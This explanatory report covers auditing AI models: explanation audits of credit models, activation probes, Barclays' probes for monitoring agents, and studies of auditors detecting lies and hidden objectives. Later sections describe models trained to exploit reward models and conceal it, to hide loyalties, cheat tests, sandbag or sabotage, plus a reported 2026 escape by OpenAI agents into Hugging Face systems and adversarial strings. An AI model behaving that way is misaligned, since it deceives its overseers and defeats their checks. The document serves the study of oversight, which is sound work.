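As the number of inputs grows, each region contains a smaller share of applicants. Suppose a region covers a fifth of applicants on each input and the inputs are unrelated. With two inputs, it contains 4% of applicants, so a sample of 250 should include about ten people to compare. With ten inputs, it contains about one applicant in ten million, so the example lender would need roughly 100 million applications to find ten.

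Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't audit explanations in the typical setting with many inputs, and that an auditor would need more access to the model. Their examples are access to its parameters or training data, but permission to submit chosen applications would also help. The example lender can create as many applicants as it likes within a region and compare the model's decisions with the rule. Their analysis leaves out SHAP, which doesn't define a region or a rule. An explanation that passes the audit could still mislead, for example by naming a harmless input that always moves together with an objectionable one.

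### An error somewhere nearby

People often argue that a decision about someone is wrong because its explanation conflicts with common sense. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, even if common sense is right, the conflict proves only that the model makes an error somewhere near that person's case.

They call a decision correct if it follows from the true probability of repayment, given the recorded facts, and the lender's threshold. They then combine three common-sense rules with three types of explanation:

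| Common-sense rule | Conflicting explanation | What the conflict proves |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar people deserve the same decision | A counterfactual that is almost identical to the applicant | A wrong decision somewhere nearby |
| Certain facts are enough to justify approval | An anchor that gives refusals to people with those facts | A wrong decision somewhere nearby |
| More of some input should never hurt | A LIME coefficient that points the other way | A wrong probability somewhere nearby |

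The first two results require the counterfactual to be close enough and the anchor to overlap enough with the rule. The third requires LIME to match the model closely.

A small example shows why the conclusion can't be stronger. Suppose a lender should approve anyone whose true chance of repayment, x, is above 0.5. Its model estimates that chance as 2x when x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant with x = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is correctly refused, while one with x = 0.26 gets 0.52 and is wrongly approved. The refused applicant could still complain that a nearly identical applicant got a loan. The LIME result is even weaker. At x = 0.60, the model's estimate falls as the true chance rises, but everyone within 0.1 of that value gets the correct decision.

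In a standard set of 1,000 German loans, Freiesleben and colleagues found that a decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382, even though asking for more money shouldn't help. They chose the closest counterfactual among all the refused applicants, and the tree had no depth limit. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70%. A better model might produce fewer such cases.

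The argument is logically correct, but the counterfactual locates the error more precisely than "somewhere nearby". The argument's own proof shows that if two people deserve the same decision and get different ones, exactly one decision is wrong. The German applicant therefore knows that the error is either the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382.

Further queries could indicate which. Suppose the bank tries 20 amounts between 1,000 and 1,700, all of which deserve the same decision, and the model refuses only 1,344. Then either the refusal is wrong or the 19 approvals are. This gives the bank a good reason to reconsider the refusal, but it doesn't prove that the refusal is wrong, because a model can be wrong about a whole range of cases, as in the example with x.

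The common-sense rule may also fail. A lender with a 10% risk threshold will refuse an applicant with a 10.01% risk and approve one with a 9.99% risk, and both decisions can be correct. A close counterfactual for an applicant near the threshold therefore doesn't indicate an error. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves note that a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may deserve different decisions because only the 18-year-old can legally sign for a loan.

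Besides incorrect data, they accept two grounds for overturning a decision: relevant evidence that the model never received, and disagreement among equally well-supported models. If the same training process produces models that refuse a person 55% of the time and approve them 45% of the time, the process must produce a wrong decision about that person at least 45% of the time, because one of the two answers is wrong. This minimum is the same quantity as the conflict ratio from the lender's 20 challengers. It applies to a model picked at random from that process, so it wouldn't transfer directly to the vendor's model, which came from a different process.

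A monitoring team often needs only the weaker conclusion. It has to find out whether the model has a fault and where to look for it, not prove that a particular applicant deserved a loan. If the model refuses an applicant a loan but approves a larger one, that is a good lead. Günther and colleagues likewise accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional misleading one does little harm.

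Almost every model is wrong somewhere, so the team should count conflicts with common sense instead of reacting to each one. For example, it might test all 4,000 of a month's refusals and find that 12 would become approvals if the applicant asked for a slightly larger loan. If the number rises to 300 after an update, the team has a reason to stop the update, even without knowing which of the 300 refusals were wrong. Finding no conflicts would be less conclusive, because the check can't detect faults that don't conflict with common sense.

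## What access to the model's internals adds

Queries can't prove that the vendor's credit model ignores the broker's code, because the code might still affect the score for some untested combination of details. Someone with access to the model's five hundred trees could search them all for any use of the code. If there is none, and the data pipeline doesn't use the code to calculate another input, changing the code can't change any score. The same search could find a branch that only one applicant in a million reaches, which 10,000 random tests would almost certainly miss.

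A language model is much harder to search because it has billions of weights, and no single one represents brokers or employment gaps. Researchers use indirect methods to find out how such a model processes an application, with mixed results so far.

### What there is to inspect

The *weights* stay the same from one application to the next until the vendor updates the model. An auditor who has them can rerun old decisions without the vendor's help, compare two versions of the model, or retrain a copy to see how it changes.

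A language model processes text in a few dozen stages called *layers*, and each layer turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers called *activations*. The activations are different for every application and may contain signs of how the model is handling a particular applicant.

A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. To get something more readable, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which nearly every number is zero:

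z = φ(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers that the second network learned, and φ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. Each entry in z is a *feature*. Researchers collect the texts on which a feature is largest, and often ask another language model to guess a label from those examples, such as "passwords and logins".

Internals can help explain how a model produced an output, but they can't show whether the output was right. They also can't reveal a concept shift, because the same application produces the same activations before and after the shift.

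### How an activation probe works

An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its inputs. It is unrelated to a counterfactual probe, which changes an application and reruns the model, although one can help to train the other. Suppose the lender runs its language model on its own computers and wants to know which refusals depend on a gap in the applicant's employment, the factor that the model's stated reasons left out. It could proceed as follows:

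1. Take several thousand past refusals and rerun each one repeatedly, with and without the gap. Label a refusal "yes" if filling the gap clearly raises the approval rate, and "no" otherwise.
2. Run each original application through the model once more and save the activations from one layer, just before the model writes its decision.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the activations.
4. Test it on applicants from a later month, and choose an alarm level that gives a tolerable number of false alarms.
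5. Run the probe on every new application, and send the alarms to a loan officer before the decision takes effect.
6. Retrain and retest the probe after every model update, because the same activation may mean something else in the new version.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability with the same formula used for the tree model's raw score. With two activations of 1.2 and −0.5, weights of 2 and 1, and a constant of −1, the sum is 0.9 and the probability is 71%. A real probe uses thousands of activations, but it adds almost no computation because the model already calculates them. Rerunning altered copies of every application would take far more computation.

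The probe's alarms are less useful when the problem is rare, even if its AUROC is the same. Say the probe catches 80% of the refusals that depend on the gap and gives a false alarm on 10% of the others. If 800 of a month's 4,000 refusals depend on the gap, the loan officer gets 640 correct alarms and 320 false ones. If only 40 do, the officer gets 32 correct alarms and 396 false ones.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. If a probe can predict an applicant's ethnic group from the activations, the model has enough information to discriminate, but it may not be doing so. Failure to find the information can be more informative than success. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence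 against such flattery than any number of harmless conversations. The auditor would still have to rule out that the classifier was too simple or was applied to the wrong layer.

### Barclays' probes for AI agents

Banks have begun to experiment with these methods. In *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models with applications to the financial services*, Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024) examined how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, distributed its attention over the words of a prompt about possible violations of fair lending law. In May 2026, two Barclays analysts published a method for monitoring AI agents through their internals in *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026). These agents can call tools such as a database search or an email program. The analysts discussed monitoring AI through its internals that October in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*,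 a podcast from the trade outlet Risk.net (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026).

The researchers trained one probe to predict whether an agent's next step required a tool, and another to predict whether the next tool call was low, medium or high risk. Both used activations recorded before the agent acted. The risk labels came from keywords in the tools' names and functions, so looking up a balance sheet counted as low risk, while sending an email or running code counted as high. They tested the method on two models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, and compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with probes on the raw activations.

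| Accuracy on new cases | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, from features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool needed, from raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Risk level, from features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk level, from raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |

Raw activations consistently gave better predictions than features. Tatsat and Shater nevertheless prefer features because an investigator can look up which ones caused an alarm. For predicting risk, the strongest Gemma features had labels about usernames, passwords and logins, which are plausible signs of risk. For predicting whether a tool was needed, many of the strongest features had labels about numbers and formal language, which would help an investigator less.

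The probe's 90.3% accuracy on risk is only slightly better than the 88.8% it would have scored by answering "low" every time, because 876 of the 987 tool calls in that test were low risk. More encouragingly, it flagged 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, with 20 false alarms.

The probe for tool need was more useful. When Tatsat and Shater replayed 760 recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 343 of the steps that needed one, about a third, and the probe flagged roughly 258 of these omissions. In the earlier test, however, the probe had wrongly predicted a need for a tool at 23% of the steps that didn't require one.

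Tatsat and Shater then applied the probes to a different benchmark without retraining. The GPT-OSS probe agreed with the correct answer about tool need at 87.7% of steps and the Gemma probe at 77.7%. Their other figures for this benchmark imply that about 88% of its steps needed a tool, so a monitor that always answered "yes" would have done as well as the GPT-OSS probe and better than the Gemma probe. They nonetheless take the results as evidence that the signal carries over.

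Tatsat and Shater also set the ten most important GPT-OSS features to zero and reran the probe, and its answer changed at four of ten steps. This shows that the probe relied on those features but, as they acknowledge, not that the agent did, because the experiment didn't change the agent's own calculation.

The study measured tool calls rather than loan decisions, so it would be most relevant to a lender whose agent could pay out loans or send letters. Such a lender would also need to run the model itself. *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, a post presenting the Barclays paper, points out that the provider keeps control of a closed model, so a firm using one has to rely on outside monitoring and the provider's safeguards.

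### How much access helps in three kinds of audit

An auditor without access to a model's internals might be able to compensate with more queries. Goyal and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by training thousands of small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it got, and how much of the target model it could see.

In the first audit, the auditor estimated the demographic parity gap of 253 classifiers it had not seen in training, using between 4 and 100 queries for each. Each classifier had five inputs. Access to internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, or 1 to 3 percentage points. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for auditors with at least 10,000 parameters. Using a larger auditor reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries.

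This is expected because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. If the example lender approves 64% of one group and 56% of another, an estimate of the gap from 50 applicants per group has a standard error of about 10 points, which falls to 1 point with 5,000 per group. The activations for the first 50 people provide little information about the next 4,950.

In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes replied to a query with the model's response to a different input. To make the
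substitution hard to spot, the developer chose the most similar case that got the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The table shows the sum of the average gains that Goyal and colleagues report for each level of access.

| What the auditor sees | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Decision only | 0.50 |
| Also the raw score | 0.58 |
| Also the last hidden layer | 0.64 |
| Also the middle hidden layer | 0.64 |
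| Also the first hidden layer | 0.69 |

An auditor that saw only the decision did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. An approval looks the same whether the model processed this applicant's application or someone else's. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains details that reveal whose application the model processed. More queries helped once the auditor could see more than the decision, but only up to about 100 per model.

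Even full access gave only 0.69 on average, and the largest single gain came from the raw score, which the lender already has. An auditor with the weights would have a much better test than any of these, because it could run the query itself and compare the result with the developer's answer.

The task in the third audit was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The training lies came from conversations in which a user asked whether a statement was true and the model had hidden instructions to deceive. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table shows average AUROC by the number of conversations available for training.

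| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Auditors with 100 conversations and access to one hidden layer thus did slightly better than auditors with 3,000 conversations and no such access. Nearly all of the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. How much access helped also depended on the model. Auditors using only the text of the reply reached 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral.

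### Lies that the probe has not seen

These results are for the kind of lie the auditors had trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the auditors on three other kinds: denying knowledge of a subject to a user with harmful intentions, giving such a user a different answer from the usual one, and misdescribing oneself in a persuasion game. With full access and all the training data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

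For the changed answers, the auditors of Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing, at 0.49 and 0.47. Auditors detected this kind of lie best when they saw only the text and a summary of the word probabilities, and did worse when they also saw hidden layers. At every level of access that included hidden layers, more training data lowered the average AUROC on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028.

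Goyal and colleagues suggest that the auditors had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie. On Llama, the drop was smallest for the persuasion game, where the instructions could also tell the model to lie. The example lender would have the same problem if it trained a probe on a model it had told to discriminate. The probe might detect the instruction and miss discrimination the model had learned from its training data.

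The study has other limits. The classifiers in the first two audits learned from artificial data with five inputs, and the lies came from a benchmark. The contour plots of the trade-offs between access, queries and size show the best of 64 runs, chosen by their scores on the test data. These results look better than an auditor with a single attempt could expect, though other plots show averages. However, a better-designed auditor might get more out of the same access.

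The study also leaves out training data and documents, which may have been as important as the weights in the best-known experiment on auditors' access.

### The auditing game of 2025

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic had four teams investigate a language model with a hidden objective. The model had been trained to exploit systematic errors in *reward models*, which grade a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three teams discovered the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three teams succeeded because they had access to the weights and the training data, while the team that could only query the model failed.

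The game varied access to the model's internals and access to its training data together, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of opening up the model, although people often cite it as evidence for doing so. Training data can reveal an objective without anyone looking at an activation, for example if a search turns up documents that describe the errors. Only one team had limited access, so its failure might have been due to the people on it.

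*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. A single agent won 13% of the time, while many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings won 42% of the time. In one run, an agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by asking questions. The researchers found that both interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning, but they gave no separate figures for each. They had also developed the agents on this game, which may have inflated the results.

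A newer experiment comes closer to separating the two, because it gave the investigators no training data. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or a habit of inventing citations. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

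| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and continuing pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and continuing a reply that the agent began | 51.6% |
| Chat, and changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't use the model's internals. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so the gain came largely from trying more prompts. Although these techniques count as black-box, they require more control over the prompt than a chat window gives, so they can't be used if a vendor offers only chat.

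The last row shows how access to internals can mislead the agent. After the researchers altered a model's activations, its output often included admissions of faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

Other tools that used internals helped with some models. Sheshadri and colleagues taught half of the models their behaviour through documents describing it and the other half through example conversations. They also used a weaker and a stronger method to discourage confessions. With the weaker method, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for document-trained models but made almost no difference for conversation-trained models. With the stronger method, the tools lowered success by about 3.5 percentage points in both groups.

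Results for individual models are just as mixed. One model was selectively sceptical about AI regulation, and chat alone uncovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. Adding sparse autoencoder features raised that to 8, but two of the black-box tools each reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the white-box tools helped uncover this, but having the model write the user's messages exposed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 on another.

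Part of the problem was that the agent often failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the features clearly pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might do better with the same tools. The hidden behaviours were also artificial, and nearly all the reported results come from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

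AuditBench doesn't support the view that access to internals decided the 2025 game, but it can't rule that out, because its models and investigators were different. It also doesn't prove that queries are always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another 2025 game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit procedure on five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an automated agent identified all three and raised no alarm about the two harmless models. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the procedure might still miss sabotage that a model tries to hide.

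### The argument over auditors' access

Much of Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access is that it helps find rare failures. With access to the model's weights, software can calculate which small change to an input would move the output most, make that change and repeat. This is harder with text because words can't change gradually, but several methods exist. Some produce apparently nonsensical strings that make a language model misbehave. A borrower could paste such a string into a loan application, but a tester who writes ordinary applications would be unlikely to try it.

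Outsiders can get some of the same benefit by developing attacks on a model whose internals they can access, then trying them on a closed model. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on closed models started this way, though they see the method as an indirect substitute for access.

White-box access also lets an auditor *fine-tune* a copy of the model (train it a little further on new examples). This can reveal abilities that earlier training had suppressed but not removed. The auditor can also test parts of a system separately. If the lender's vendor had put a filter on its language model to catch biased refusals, an outsider would see only the combined result. An auditor who could remove the filter would see how much bias it was hiding and what might happen if it failed.

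The case for access also extends to training data and documentation. If a model gives lower scores to borrowers from one district, the cause may be that the training data contained few of them. An auditor could find this by counting the training cases from that district, but couldn't see it directly in the weights.

Companies most often object that access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards. A company could let auditors run their analyses on its servers without seeing the weights, or give them a mock version of the model for preparing tests. Auditors could also work on the company's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Non-disclosure agreements would cover what auditors learn. Casper and colleagues concede that an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of seemingly harmless data,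 and that nobody has yet built remote access that is comprehensive, flexible and secure.

Withholding access to a model's internals doesn't fully protect its secrets either. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use ordinary queries to extract training data or train a copy of the model. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors of leading AI companies to have deep access. Under their proposal, only a few members of the audit team would see the most sensitive material, or an AI would summarise it. They define four levels of assurance, and at the highest level an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They say the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

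In practice, companies can grant much narrower access. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, so they lacked even black-box access to it, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

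Another objection is that inspecting internals takes specialists, computing power and often a lot of preparation. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their white-box tools in several stages before an agent could use it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors could negotiate with companies, accepting less access in exchange for more queries or computing power. In their results, this is a good trade for measuring a fairness gap. For detecting lies, it makes up much of the difference on average, but not all of it. If a developer misreports decisions, more queries don't help an auditor who sees only those decisions.

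A better argument for testing from outside is that it is more reliable. Queries work on any type of model, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes, whereas an activation probe has to be rebuilt for each one and may fail on faults it wasn't trained to detect. Casper and colleagues accept that methods for interpreting internals are imperfect, but they argue for having both kinds of evidence. An unreliable probe therefore weakens their case only if it replaces the queries or auditors trust it too much.

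Casper and colleagues also quote Google's 2021 claim, made while lobbying the EU over the AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. They call this unsubstantiated. AuditBench gives the claim some support for open-ended investigations, at least with current tools, although it studied activations rather than source code. The experiment on misreported decisions is evidence against the claim.

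Access to the weights is also useful only if they are from the model in use, and a vendor could hand over an outdated version. The lender can check by rerunning some of last month's logged applications on the weights it received and comparing the results with the log.
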